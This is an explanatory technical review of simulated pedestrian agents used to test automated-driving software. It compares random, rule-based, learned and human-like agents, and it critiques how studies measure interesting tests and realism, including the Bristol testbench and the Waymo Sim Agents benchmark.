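# Random, rule-based and learned pedestrians in automated-driving simulators: realistic behaviour against the discovery of edge cases

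## Why driving software is tested against simulated pedestrians

An automated vehicle (AV) is a road vehicle that software drives. Developers test this software in simulators, which are programs that model a road, the car and other road users. A piece of code called a pedestrian agent controls each simulated pedestrian, deciding from moment to moment whether the pedestrian stands still, walks on, turns back or crosses. Some agents choose moves at random, some follow fixed rules, some calculate or learn which moves will be difficult for the car to handle, and some imitate the way real people cross. The choice of agent matters because most of the test consists of avoiding the pedestrian.

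Pedestrians make up about 22% of road deaths worldwide, according to the World Health Organization. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a reason to take pedestrians seriously in testing. They are also harder to model than drivers. Traffic rules and the mechanics of a car keep a driver's movements within fairly narrow limits, while a person on foot can stop, speed up or turn round in a single step, for reasons including eyesight and impatience.

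### What happens in a test

Engineers call the driving software the system under test and the code around it the testbench. Each test has a specification that sets out the road and where the car and pedestrians start. The simulator then moves forward in small time steps, or ticks. At each tick, every pedestrian agent receives a description of its surroundings, such as the distance to the car, and returns an action. The driving software receives its own view of the road and returns steering and braking commands. The simulator then moves the pedestrians and the car accordingly.

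*An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2019) describes a testbench of this kind, built in Bristol. It runs in one-second ticks and logs every position in a database, which a checker goes through after the run. The checker tests an assertion, a rule that the engineers want to hold in every run. In this testbench, the rule was that if a pedestrian enters the car's path while there is still room to brake or steer clear, the car must not hit them. A run in which nobody enters the path cannot break this rule, so it gives no evidence about the software.

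Tests also differ in whether the simulated pedestrians react to the car. The most direct way to put real people into a simulator is to replay recordings of them. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that most companies in the field keep a stock of recorded situations for this purpose. The replayed behaviour is authentic and engineers can repeat it exactly, but the recorded person was reacting to another car. If the software under test brakes a second earlier than that car did, a real pedestrian might take the chance to cross, while the replayed one still does what the recorded person did. The simulated encounter then differs from the one recorded, and perhaps from any that would happen on a real road.

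In a closed-loop test, the vehicle and the pedestrian respond to each other at every tick. The pedestrian therefore needs a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does, such as "If the car is more than 40 metres away, cross; otherwise wait." Ding and colleagues note that a policy is more flexible than a fixed path but gives the engineer less control over what the test will contain. Wang and colleagues ran closed-loop tests by connecting Autoware, an open-source driving program, to CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator. Autoware had to detect the pedestrian through simulated sensors and revise its plan as the pedestrian moved. In the study by Chance and colleagues, some pedestrians react to the car, but the car does not react to them. It drives straight ahead at constant speed and never brakes, because the study compares ways of generating tests and does not evaluate the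 car's performance.

### Timing an encounter

Researchers describe an encounter between a car and a pedestrian mostly in seconds. If a car travelling at 30 km/h (about 8.3 metres a second) is 50 metres from a crossing point, its time to arrival (TTA), the time it would take to reach that point at its present speed, is six seconds. A pedestrian at the kerb has to judge whether that is long enough to cross. In this decision, called gap acceptance, the pedestrian either accepts the gap by crossing ahead of the car or rejects it by letting the car pass.

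Suppose this pedestrian sets off at once and clears the conflict point, where the two paths cross, after three seconds. The car arrives three seconds later. The gap between the pedestrian clearing the point and the car reaching it is the post-encroachment time (PET), and a small value means a near miss. If the pedestrian had hesitated for two seconds before setting off, the PET would have been one second. Wang and colleagues treat any PET below 1.5 seconds as safety-critical.

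Time to collision (TTC) is the distance between two road users on a collision course divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. If the pedestrian freezes in the lane when the car is 25 metres away, TTC is three seconds. In tests by Chance and colleagues, the car travelled at 9 metres a second and needed 12 metres to stop, so they counted any collision with a TTC under 1.33 seconds as unavoidable. Unlike TTC, time to arrival (TTA) can be calculated for a car approaching a crossing even if the pedestrian never leaves the kerb. Post-encroachment time (PET) can be calculated only after both have passed.

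### Why road driving is too slow

The alternative to simulation is to put the car on the road and count what goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive for the count to mean anything. Their benchmark was the American death rate in 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a fatal crash, the chance of n clean miles in a row is R to the power n. The confidence C that the true rate is no worse than the benchmark, after n clean miles, is one minus that number, which gives

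n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

Automated cars would have to drive roughly 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of American drivers. That distance is about three divided by the American death rate per mile, and a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. Chance and colleagues cite this estimate as a reason to use simulation, and add that Britain's death rate per distance driven was half the American one in 2018, so matching it would require twice the mileage.

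This argument applies only to deaths. Injuries are about seventy times more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to draw some conclusions about the injury rate. The figure of 275 million miles for deaths is optimistic because it assumes that the fleet never kills anyone. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

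Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016. Waymo, the American robotaxi operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation. Its total three months earlier was a little over 220 million, and in March the company reported a pace of more than 4 million miles a week. At about 50 million miles a quarter, driving 275 million miles takes about sixteen months, but the 8.8 billion would still take more than forty years.

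These miles, however, are driven after release. Waymo describes its road record as retrospective, and judges each new version of the software beforehand through a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough to deploy. Even a very long road record also contains few dangerous encounters with pedestrians, so it gives engineers little material for finding further faults. Over the 271.3 million miles, Waymo counts seven pedestrian crashes with injuries, compared with the 93 expected under its benchmark for human drivers.

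### Why most simulated tests are uninformative

Simulation avoids the waiting and danger of road testing, provided that the results carry over to real vehicles, but it does not by itself make the tests worth running.

The easiest way to fill a simulator with tests is to have a computer generate them, using a technique from chip design. Checking a chip can take up to 70% of the design effort, and nobody can try every possible input, so engineers rely on pseudo-random test generation, in which a program draws the inputs from a sequence of numbers that looks random but is completely determined by a starting value, the seed. The same seed always yields the same tests, so engineers can reproduce a failure. The University of Bristol's *Test Generation* page lists work on both microelectronics and automated vehicles, and vehicle testing has also adopted the chip-design terms "testbench" and "assertion".

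Chance and colleagues class the autonomous vehicle as a "responder", a system that reacts continually to its surroundings, so a test has to keep interacting with it over time. A list of inputs written in advance does this poorly, so they use agents, which can adjust to what the car does.

Random generation produces variety quickly, but many of its tests are invalid. For instance, a pedestrian may start too far away to reach the car's path in time at an ordinary walking pace. Constraints remove these tests, but most of the valid ones that remain never trigger collision avoidance, because the pedestrian stays on the pavement or crosses long after the car has passed. In others, the pedestrian steps out a few metres in front of the car, too late for any software to stop it. Engineers want the narrow range of tests between these extremes. The Bristol researchers call a test interesting if a pedestrian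 enters the vehicle's path while a collision is still avoidable.

How narrow the band is depends on the set-up. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) repeated the 2019 comparison with more kinds of agent on nearly the same test road. A single pedestrian moving at random produced an interesting test in 3.8% of runs, or about one in 26.

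### Two demands on a pedestrian agent

An engineer therefore wants a pedestrian agent that often creates situations in which the car has to avoid a collision. The agent should also behave as a person might, because a failure in a situation that no real pedestrian would cause is weak evidence of a fault worth fixing. The usual definition of an edge case includes both demands, since it describes a situation that is rare but possible on real roads and could expose a fault in the driving software.

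Making simulated pedestrians realistic can conflict with using them to find edge cases. Suppose a pedestrian looking at a phone steps off the kerb when a car is three seconds away. People do this, and good software should cope with it. If the car fails to brake, the simulator logs a contact. It also logs one when a pedestrian runs into the front of a car that has already stopped, although that car could have done nothing more and hardly anyone runs at stopped cars. The second kind of collision is much easier to arrange because it requires only a pedestrian that heads for the car, with no lapse of attention or unlucky timing. A program searching for collisions will therefore tend to find many of this kind.

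Tuning a car on unrealistically dangerous tests can also make it drive worse. When Wang and colleagues tuned a car's braking distance against an exaggerated jaywalker, the car braked far too early. It lost an average of 0.25 seconds per encounter, compared with 0.05 seconds for a car tuned on near misses with a more human-like pedestrian. However, a simulator with only realistic pedestrians will mostly produce uneventful crossings, because most people usually look before they cross.

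In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main public datasets and found few near misses in any of the recordings of real streets. The simulated datasets contained many dangerous encounters, but their pedestrians did not act like people. To generate scenarios that were both realistic and dangerous, the team had only 336 real safety-critical encounters to start from. Four years earlier, Ding and colleagues had judged that most methods could not achieve both.

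The two demands are logically compatible. A child who runs into the road after a ball, the example Ding and colleagues use, is both realistic and very dangerous. The demands conflict when an agent produces such moments so often that its behaviour no longer resembles any real pedestrian's. Chance and colleagues reported that their agents could behave naturally without producing fewer interesting tests. However, they compared these agents with random pedestrians, which do badly on both counts, so the result is little evidence about whether better agents face a trade-off. In Franco-Vivo's results, the agent that produced the most interesting tests was not the one the study scored as most natural.

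### The kinds of pedestrian agent

The simplest agents are random. At each tick they take any available step at random or, in the constrained version, walk along the pavement and cross at a random moment. Rule-based agents act on fixed conditions. A proximity agent crosses once the car comes within a set distance, and an election agent follows the same rule, except that only one of the nearby pedestrians crosses. CARLA's built-in pedestrian is also rule-based. It walks to a destination and avoids whatever is close, but has no model of the decision to cross.

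Franco-Vivo's optimising agent uses model predictive control (MPC), an engineering method. At each step, the agent forecasts the next stretch of time and picks the moves with the lowest penalty, which increases with both its distance from the car and the time it spends in the road.

Learning agents work out a policy from experience. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did, such as one point for a near miss and minus one for every second spent standing in the road. An agent that wanders about at first may learn over thousands of runs to wait until the car is close and then step out. Q-learning, the variant in Franco-Vivo's study, keeps a running estimate of the expected reward for each action in each situation. Ding and colleagues explain that when researchers use reinforcement learning to generate tests, the pedestrian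 is the learning agent and the car under test is part of its environment.

The last two families are named for their purpose. Adversarial pedestrians are designed to cause collisions or near misses, and one well-known example is called the "suicidal pedestrian". Human-like models reproduce measured human crossing behaviour, including differences between individuals. Technique and purpose are separate choices. For example, Wang and colleagues cite work that uses reinforcement learning to train pedestrians to hit cars, and other work that uses it to train them to cross the way people do.

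## How interesting tests and realistic behaviour are measured

Comparing these agents means measuring how often each one produces a test worth running and how closely its behaviour resembles a person's. The Bristol studies count a test as worth running if a pedestrian enters a certain strip of road in front of the car, and they use a points system to estimate realism. The strip works well for its purpose, but the points system is much weaker, and other researchers have developed better measures of realism.

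### The test road

Chance and colleagues modelled a straight road 99 metres long, with two 6-metre lanes and a 3-metre pavement on each side. A grid of 1.5-metre squares divides the scene into 792 cells. The car, which is three cells long and two wide, is the only traffic. It drives along the left-hand lane at 9 metres a second, or six cells per one-second tick, and covers the length of the road in eleven ticks. It never brakes or steers. Pedestrians walk at 1.4 metres a second, which the grid rounds to one cell per tick, so they take eight ticks to cross both lanes.

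Pedestrians start at random places on the pavement, excluding those from which nobody could reach the car's path in time. The experiment number is the random seed, so every kind of agent gets the same list of starting positions, and one cannot do better than another because of lucky placement. The team ran each kind of agent 1,000 times for each number of pedestrians. Bristol's Trustworthy Systems Lab, which published the code, lists twelve pedestrian counts: one to ten, 15 and 20. A run stops when it produces an interesting test or the car reaches the end of the road.

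### The precondition zone

The precondition zone starts 12 metres ahead of the car, where the car's stopping distance ends, and extends another 9 metres (six cells), the distance the car drives in one tick. At 9 m/s, the car would reach the near edge in 12/9 = 1.33 seconds and the far edge, 21 metres ahead, in 2.33 seconds.

The zone travels with the car and moves forward by exactly its own length at each tick. A test presumably counts as interesting whether the pedestrian steps into the zone or is already in the lane when the zone arrives. The zone's far edge is set for convenience. A pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead may also force the car to slow down, but that test counts only if the pedestrian is still in the lane a tick later. A longer zone would raise every agent's hit rate, the share of all tests that are interesting, so the rates are useful for comparing agents on this road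 but mean little on their own.

An interesting test gives the driving software an opportunity to fail. A test can be interesting even if the software doesn't fail, and even if a car that never brakes would miss the pedestrian. For example, a pedestrian who enters the car's 3-metre path at the far edge and keeps walking clears it in about 2.1 seconds, just before the car arrives.

Chance and colleagues count opportunities because only a pedestrian in the zone sets off the car's collision-avoidance logic. Collision counts would have depended on the car as much as on the pedestrian, and every agent would have looked useless against a car that brakes well. However, a hit rate doesn't measure how hard the tests are, so an agent could reach 100% by repeating one easy encounter.

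### The behaviour score

Chance and colleagues measured realism with points. A pedestrian loses one point for every tick that passes and another five for every tick in the road, and gains 100 for entering the precondition zone. The maximum is 94 (100 − 1 − 5), for a pedestrian who starts right beside the zone and steps into it at the first tick. The road penalty is based on the general observation that people walk on pavements and use the road only to cross it. The one-point deduction is meant to encourage short tests and has little to do with realism.

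Applying these rules to four invented pedestrians shows what the score favours:

| What the pedestrian does | Ticks | Ticks in the road | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks along the pavement, then steps out in front of the car | 6 | 2 | 100 − 6 − 10 = 84 |
| Wanders in and out of the road until the car is close | 9 | 5 | 100 − 9 − 25 = 66 |
| Waits on the pavement until the car has gone | 11 | 0 | −11 |
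| Crosses the whole road well ahead of the car | 11 | 8 | −11 − 40 = −51 |

The two pedestrians who behave most like ordinary people score lowest, because the reward for a successful test outweighs everything else. They would be left out of the 2019 results, where the published averages cover only successful tests. An agent that loiters in the road in nine runs and succeeds by chance in the tenth is scored only on the tenth. Leaving out unsuccessful runs is also why all four kinds of agent scored about the same when the pedestrian was alone.

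The score is not based on measurements of people. *Automated Approaches to Test Generation in Simulation-based Verification* (Chance, 2022), a set of slides about the project, lists realism among the properties of a good test and proposes "Compare to reality" as the way to measure it. But the realism results in the slides are based on time spent in the road. In the published code, the reward and both penalties are settings that any user can change.

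Chance and colleagues recognised that leaving out the failed tests made their agents look better, so they added a combined score, which multiplies the behaviour score by the hit rate and divides by 1,000. Apart from the scaling, this is the average over all tests with every failure counted as zero. The combined score is fairer but still too high, because a pedestrian who spends ten ticks of a failed run in the empty right-hand lane would score −61, not zero. Multiplying also hides any trade-off between realism and hit rate, since a gain in one can cancel a loss in the other.

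One of the published combined scores looks like a misprint. With three pedestrians, the summary table gives 1.470 for the election agents and 0.540 for the proximity agents, but according to the text the proximity agents were ahead. Multiplying the scores in Chance's slides by the hit rates gives about 0.60 for the election agents and 0.67 for the proximity agents, which agrees with the text.

### The 2025 study and its coverage measures

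Franco-Vivo rebuilt the road in CAV-Gym, a later Bristol simulator in which pedestrians are not confined to a grid. The study compares six kinds of agent: random, constrained random, proximity, election, Q-learning and model predictive control (MPC). It tests each kind in groups of one to five pedestrians, with five runs of 100 tests for each group size, or 15,000 tests in total.

With 500 tests per group, small differences in hit rate could be due to chance. A single random pedestrian produced an interesting test in 19 of 500 runs (3.8%), and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.4% to 5.9%. The 14.1% for a single MPC pedestrian would be 70.5 tests, so that figure must contain an error or come from a different number of runs. Hit rates from one study also don't predict those in the other. Three random pedestrians produced an interesting test in 42.7% of runs in the 2019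 study, but five produced one in only 22.8% of runs in the 2025 study.

The 2025 behaviour scores come from CAV-Gym's "simple scoring system", but Franco-Vivo does not list the points. All the published averages are negative, which suggests that failed tests now count, and the scores cannot be compared with those from 2019. The comparison between agents may also favour the MPC agent, because it chooses its moves partly to keep its time in the road short, and CAV-Gym may penalise time in the road as the 2019 score did.

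Franco-Vivo's main addition is coverage, a family of software-testing measures of how much of the space of possible tests a set of tests has reached. Situation coverage counts the different situations the agents have generated, including the starting positions and the conditions at a given moment. Action coverage measures how varied the agents' responses to their surroundings are. Franco-Vivo also calculated scenario coverage, which measures how scenes develop over time, but dropped it because it added nothing to situation coverage.

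Random agents score very well on these measures. An agent that moves erratically rarely does the same thing twice, so 500 tests contain many different situations and actions, most of them far from the car and of no use to an engineer. The rule for ending a test also favours them. A test stops once it becomes interesting, so an agent that quickly gets in front of the car has fewer ticks in which to generate new situations. With few pedestrians, the agents with the highest hit rates therefore had the lowest situation coverage.

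Franco-Vivo interprets high coverage as a sign of erratic movement in the random agents, but as a sign of realistic, flexible behaviour in the Q-learning and MPC agents. Coverage measures only variety, so it cannot distinguish between the two. Someone looking for faults would find it more useful to count only the different kinds of interesting test, such as those in which the pedestrian comes from the left or the right, or enters the near or far end of the zone.

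### Comparing crossings with those of real people

Some checks on realism need no human data. *STRIDE* (2026), which automatically evaluates simulated pedestrian movement, first checks physical feasibility, meaning that pedestrians do not overlap, pass through walls, jump from place to place or accelerate impossibly. Further layers cover speed, direction, and how groups form and change over time. These checks catch gross errors but do not directly test the decision to cross at the kerb.

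Researchers usually examine that decision with a gap-acceptance curve, which plots the share of pedestrians who cross before the car against the car's time to arrival (TTA). Wang and colleagues placed the car 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds from a zebra crossing, ran 20 simulations at each setting and counted how often the pedestrian crossed first. Twenty runs are enough to distinguish a pedestrian who always crosses from one who sometimes does, but too few to determine the shape of the curve, since an observed 50% is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 30% to 70%.

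People accept a gap more often when the car is further away in time, so their acceptance curve rises with the time gap. Some studies also find that, for the same time gap, people accept more often when the car is faster, probably because they judge partly by distance. A car four seconds away is 33 metres off at 30 km/h and 56 metres off at 50 km/h. The Bristol proximity agent's curve would fall as the time gap grows, because the agent sets off only once the car has come close, but the behaviour score does not measure this.

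A gap-acceptance curve doesn't show what pedestrians do after the first step, such as freezing in the lane or running back. It also averages over people. If half of a simulated population crosses at a TTA of five seconds, each pedestrian may be equally likely to cross or wait, or half may be bold and half cautious. The difference matters for testing because the bold half will also accept shorter gaps.

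The distribution of post-encroachment times (PETs) shows how close the encounters came to a collision. A simulator is too tame if every pedestrian clears the conflict point at least five seconds before the car arrives, and too dangerous if half of the PETs are below one second. But PET depends on both the car and the pedestrian. If the car brakes earlier, PET changes even if the pedestrian behaves the same way, so simulated PETs can match recorded ones because the pedestrian's and the car's errors cancel out. A calm walk and a panicked sprint can also produce the same PET.

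A broader approach is to check a model against a list of known pedestrian behaviours. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) lists ten, drawn from earlier research. Six concern the start of a crossing, including hesitation and growing impatience. Two concern behaviour in the road, namely abandoning the crossing and running or stepping back from danger. The last two concern whether pedestrians cross several lanes in one go or one at a time. The team observed some of these behaviours across 6,000 simulated crossings and used special tests for the rest. By the team's count, CARLA's built-in pedestrian shows three of the ten and the "suicidal pedestrian" shows none.

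The list covers far more than a single curve does, but it is an easier test than it looks. Wang, Ebel and colleagues compare their model with human figures where comparable ones exist. For the other behaviours, the model passes if the effect goes in the right direction, whatever its size. For example, a simulated pedestrian passes on hesitation whether it hesitates twice or fifty times as often in heavy traffic.

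Their test of impatience also can't distinguish impatience from a constant willingness to cross. The team repeatedly offered the simulated pedestrian the same short gap and took the rising cumulative share of acceptances as evidence of impatience. But a cumulative share can't fall, and it rises even if the pedestrian never becomes more willing to cross. A pedestrian with a constant 10% chance of accepting each gap will have crossed in 10% of trials after one gap, 19% after two and 27% after three. Evidence of impatience would be a rising chance of accepting the next gap in trials where the pedestrian is still waiting.

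### Trajectory error and the Waymo benchmark

Researchers with recordings of real traffic can let a model continue a recorded scene and compare the simulated pedestrian's path with the real one. The usual measure is average displacement error, the mean distance between the simulated and recorded positions over all time steps. It suits short predictions, but it is a poor test of a simulated pedestrian because the recorded person might reasonably have done something else.

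Root-mean-square error (RMSE), which gives large mistakes more weight, can be lower for an unrealistic model than for a realistic one. Suppose that half of the pedestrians at a kerb wait and half cross, and that the two groups are 6 metres apart after four seconds. A model that picks one of these actions at random is exactly right half the time and 6 metres off the other half. A model that always places the pedestrian midway, standing in the lane, is 3 metres off every time, although no real pedestrian did this. Both models have an average error of 3 metres, but the RMSE is 4.2 metres for the random model and 3 metres for the midway one. *Beyond RMSE* (2022) illustrates the problem with real motorway driving data, testing three machine-learned models for specific human habits. The models reproduced some simple habits, such as the car that is ahead merging first, but struggled with courtesy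 lane changes, and the error figures did little to show which habits were missing.

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), the best-known benchmark for simulated road users, defines realistic agents as those whose behaviour has the same distribution as recorded traffic. A model receives about one second of a recorded scene and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds, including the cars, cyclists and pedestrians. For each of nine quantities, such as speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions, the evaluator builds a histogram from the 32 versions and looks up the probability of the recorded value. If a pedestrian is walking in 24 versions and standing still in eight, and the real pedestrian stood still, the model gets a likelihood of 0.25 for that moment. The final score is a weighted average in which collisions and leaving the road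 count double.

The 2023 results show how far displacement error can diverge from this measure:

| Model | Realism score | Average displacement error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Random motion | 0.155 | 50.7 |
| Constant speed and direction | 0.287 | 7.9 |
| MTR+++ | 0.608 | 2.1 |
| MVTE (winner) | 0.645 | 3.9 |
| The recorded future itself, copied 32 times | 0.722 | 0 |

The winner's average error was almost twice that of MTR+++. Even the real future scores below 1, because the evaluator pools each run's time steps, which allows a model to do the right things at slightly different moments.

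The benchmark is less informative about pedestrians than its overall score suggests. Under the rules on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, time to collision and red-light violations now count for vehicles only. The remaining measures describe how a pedestrian moves and how close other objects are, but none directly measures whether the pedestrian chose a sensible gap in traffic. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the benchmark also scores only some road users, mainly those with long enough recordings. The paper adds a comparison of behaviour distributions and a count of abnormal events, both covering everything that moves.

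Rare behaviour is even harder to score. If one pedestrian in a thousand steps out without looking, a perfect model would include this in only about 3% of its sets of 32 simulated futures, so a model whose pedestrians never do it would score almost as well. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings contain few such events, and warn that removing collisions from a simulation can also remove distracted people who exist in reality.

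Errors in the recorded data can distort the score in the other direction. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene where the recording contains a collision, apparently by mistake, and models that avoided the collision scored lower than models that reproduced it. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse added artificial collisions to simulated traffic and found that ten collisions in a single simulated future scored much like one. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, collided more often and completed its task less often than another model that scored 0.725. A high score on this benchmark is good evidence that traffic looks ordinary, but weak evidence about the encounters that matter most in testing.

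### The probability of each action

Researchers who search for collisions need a measure that applies to a single pedestrian's behaviour, often with no recording to compare it with. Adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely way to make a car crash, uses the probability of each action under a model of normal walking. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) approximates this with the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single quantity is the number of standard deviations between an action and the expected one. If the expected acceleration is zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared, a burst of 1.5 has a distance of 3. The search adds up these distances as penalties over the run, so collisions that require few strange movements are penalised less.

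The result depends on the walking model. If the model predicts that a pedestrian will continue at the same pace, walking into the path of a car at that pace incurs no penalty, while stopping abruptly to avoid the car incurs a large one. Real people's actions depend on where the car is and whether they have noticed it. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which applied the method at a pedestrian crossing, acknowledges this dependence on the model and leaves a more realistic pedestrian model to future work.

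### Asking people to judge

The remaining approach is to show people simulated behaviour and ask them whether it looks real. In *Crowdsourced Qualitative Evaluation of Pedestrian Movement Models*, participants rated pedestrians in a 3D scene without knowing whether the movement came from a model or a recorded path.

Realism ratings depend on what the raters judge. *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark for computer-generated driving videos, rates "pedestrian realism" on a ten-point scale, using criteria such as limb proportions, clothing, shading and smooth movement. A pedestrian could therefore get full marks while stepping into the road at a moment when no real person would.

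Viewers can misjudge which crowd is real even when appearance plays no part. For *A Turing test for crowds*, Webster and Amos (2020) took recordings of people walking through a university building and made simulated crowds with matching numbers, entrances and exits. They drew both as moving dots seen from above, showed 384 students six pairs and asked which crowd in each pair was real. The students averaged 1.6 right answers, while guessing would give three on average. If the crowds had been indistinguishable, about 3% of the students would have got all six right or all six wrong, but more than 40% did. This suggests that the students could tell the crowds apart but tended to take the simulated one for the real one.

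Webster and Amos conclude that untrained people have an idealised picture of how crowds move. The simulated walkers averaged 1.63 metres a second, against 1.17 for people in a sample of recordings. A numerical comparison would show this as a large error, but the students still chose the simulated walkers as real. A simulated pedestrian that fools untrained viewers may therefore match their expectations better than it matches real behaviour. In a follow-up, *Crowd-Sourced Identification of Characteristics of Collective Human Motion*, new participants watched films of real crowds before the test, and their classifications improved. People who rate simulated road crossings may need similar preparation, with recordings of real near misses as well as ordinary crossings.

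## Pedestrians that move at random or follow rules

The simplest pedestrian agents need no training and no data on human behaviour. Random numbers or a few fixed conditions determine their moves, so an engineer can work out in advance roughly how often they will create a useful test. A single pedestrian on the Bristol test road seldom creates one. A rule such as "cross when the car is near" doubles or triples the rate, but most runs still produce no useful test, usually because of timing.

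### Moving at random

Each second, the random agent in the 2019 Bristol study either stands still or moves one cell forward, backward, left or right. Its choice doesn't depend on the car or on its own previous move. If the five actions are equally likely, a pedestrian at the kerb has a 1 in 625 chance of walking straight across the near lane, because this takes four forward moves in a row. Most of the moves cancel out, so in the eleven seconds the car needs to cover the road, the pedestrian typically ends up only about two cells (3 metres) nearer to the far pavement or further from it.

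At each step, Franco-Vivo's random agent picks a new random action with probability epsilon (ε) and otherwise repeats its last one. With ε at 0.1, it makes a new choice once every ten steps on average, so it may walk in a straight line for some time before stopping or turning. With ε at 1, it makes a new choice at every step, like the 2019 agent. A low ε makes the movement look less jittery, but because the agent starts by standing still, it may not move until the car has nearly gone.

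Neither version reacts to traffic. A random agent is as likely to step out when the car is two seconds away as when it is ten, so its gap-acceptance curve is flat.

### Crossing at a random moment

For the constrained random agent, only the moment of crossing is random. In Franco-Vivo's version, the agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 at each step and starts crossing if it is below ε.

A simplified example shows why this seldom works. Suppose that the pedestrian will enter the precondition zone only by setting off at step 5. It must then stay on the pavement for four steps, which has a probability of (1 − ε)^4, and set off at the fifth, which has a probability of ε. If the right moment is step k, the chance of success is

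ε(1 − ε)^(k − 1).

This is highest when ε equals 1/k. For step 5 the best value is therefore 0.2, and even then the pedestrian succeeds in only about 8% of runs:

| ε | Sets off too early | Sets off at step 5 | Sets off too late or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18.5% | 4.1% | 77.4% |
| 0.2 | 59.0% | 8.2% | 32.8% |
| 0.5 | 93.8% | 3.1% | 3.1% |

The best possible rate falls as the right moment to set off comes later, and is 3.9% for step 10. It is higher when the window is wider, reaching about 15% if setting off at either step 5 or step 6 would work. On the real test road, the right moment also varies between runs with the pedestrian's starting position, so no single ε is best for every run.

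A higher ε also puts more pedestrians in the road at times that are useless for testing. With ε at 0.2, for every pedestrian who sets off at the right step, about seven have already crossed in front of a distant car. These early crossings lower the behaviour score, even though they are normal. With one pedestrian, the constrained random agent had the worst average behaviour score in the 2025 study, −6.0, compared with −4.2 for the purely random agent. The random agent scored better partly because it often fails to cross the road.

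Franco-Vivo attributes the constrained agent's results to a low ε, which made the agent more likely to cross and so produced more interesting but less realistic tests. Under the rule in the same paper, however, a low ε makes the agent cross less often. It could still raise the hit rate, as the change from 0.5 to 0.2 does in the table, by keeping pedestrians on the pavement until the car is closer, but not by making them cross more. Either the program uses ε in the opposite way to the rule, or the explanation is mistaken. The paper gives no value for ε that would show which is true.

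### Crossing when the car is near

The proximity agent sets off once the car is within a fixed distance. Franco-Vivo measures this distance in a straight line, so for a pedestrian at (x, y), a car at (x_c, y_c) and a threshold d, the agent crosses when

√((x − x_c)² + (y − y_c)²) < d.

Chance and colleagues use city-block distance, which adds the distance along the road to the distance across it. They set the threshold at 15 cells.

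The election agent uses the same threshold, but only the nearest pedestrian within range crosses. Chance and colleagues added this rule because a whole group stepping out at once looks unnatural. A single pedestrian is always the nearest, so it behaves exactly like a proximity agent.

### How far away the car should be

The proximity rule works only if the threshold allows for the time the pedestrian takes to reach the car's path. During that time, the car keeps moving. To produce an interesting test, the car must still be between 12 and 21 metres away when the pedestrian steps into its path, so

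trigger distance = car speed × (walking distance ÷ walking speed) + 12 to 21 metres.

A pedestrian walking 3 metres at 1.4 metres a second takes 2.14 seconds, in which time a car at 9 metres a second covers 19.3 metres. The pedestrian should therefore set off when the car is about 31 to 40 metres away. The next table gives the same calculation for other starting points, assuming that the car keeps to the middle of its 6-metre lane.

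| Where the pedestrian starts | Walk to the car's path | Walking time | Trigger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the near kerb | 1.5 m | 1.1 s | 22–31 m |
| Middle of the near pavement | 3 m | 2.1 s | 31–40 m |
| Back of the near pavement | 4.5 m | 3.2 s | 41–50 m |
| At the far kerb | 7.5 m | 5.4 s | 60–69 m |

The lower limits are strict, because a pedestrian who sets off any later steps out inside the stopping distance or walks into the side of the car. The upper limits are less strict, because a pedestrian who sets off a little early may still be in the car's path when the precondition zone arrives, which probably counts as a hit too. A threshold of about 45 metres would therefore work for most of the near pavement. It would fail for the far pavement, because a pedestrian setting off from the far kerb at that moment would still be half a metre short of the car's path when the front of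 the car arrived.

The 15-cell threshold that Chance and colleagues report equals 22.5 metres, which seems far too short. Measured as city-block distance, it leaves at most 19.5 metres along the road for the pedestrian with 3 metres to walk. The car covers this in 2.2 seconds and the pedestrian needs 2.1 seconds to reach its path, so the pedestrian would step out right in front of the car. Even a pedestrian starting from the near kerb would enter the path when the car was only about its stopping distance away. Yet the study reports that proximity agents produced many interesting tests, with a hit rate of 85.5% for three pedestrians, so the threshold cannot work quite as the paper describes.

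The Trustworthy Systems Lab's guide to the code does not resolve this. It says that pedestrians cross once the car is within a trigger radius, but not what the radius is or where the program measures it from. Chance's slides give the rule as "r<15", without a unit. A possible explanation is that the program measures from the start of the precondition zone, 12 metres ahead of the car. The pedestrian with 3 metres to walk would then set off when the car was up to 31.5 metres away, which is just enough. Until someone traces the rule in the code, the figure of 15 cells is neither safe to copy nor evidence that the agents are badly timed.

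A trigger based on time would avoid much of this difficulty. The pedestrian would set off when the car's time to arrival equalled the walking time plus 1.33 to 2.33 seconds, or about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds for a 3-metre walk. If the car's speed changed, the program would only need to update the braking allowance. With a fixed trigger distance, a faster car also covers more of that distance during the walk: at 50 km/h, nearly 30 metres while the pedestrian walks 3.

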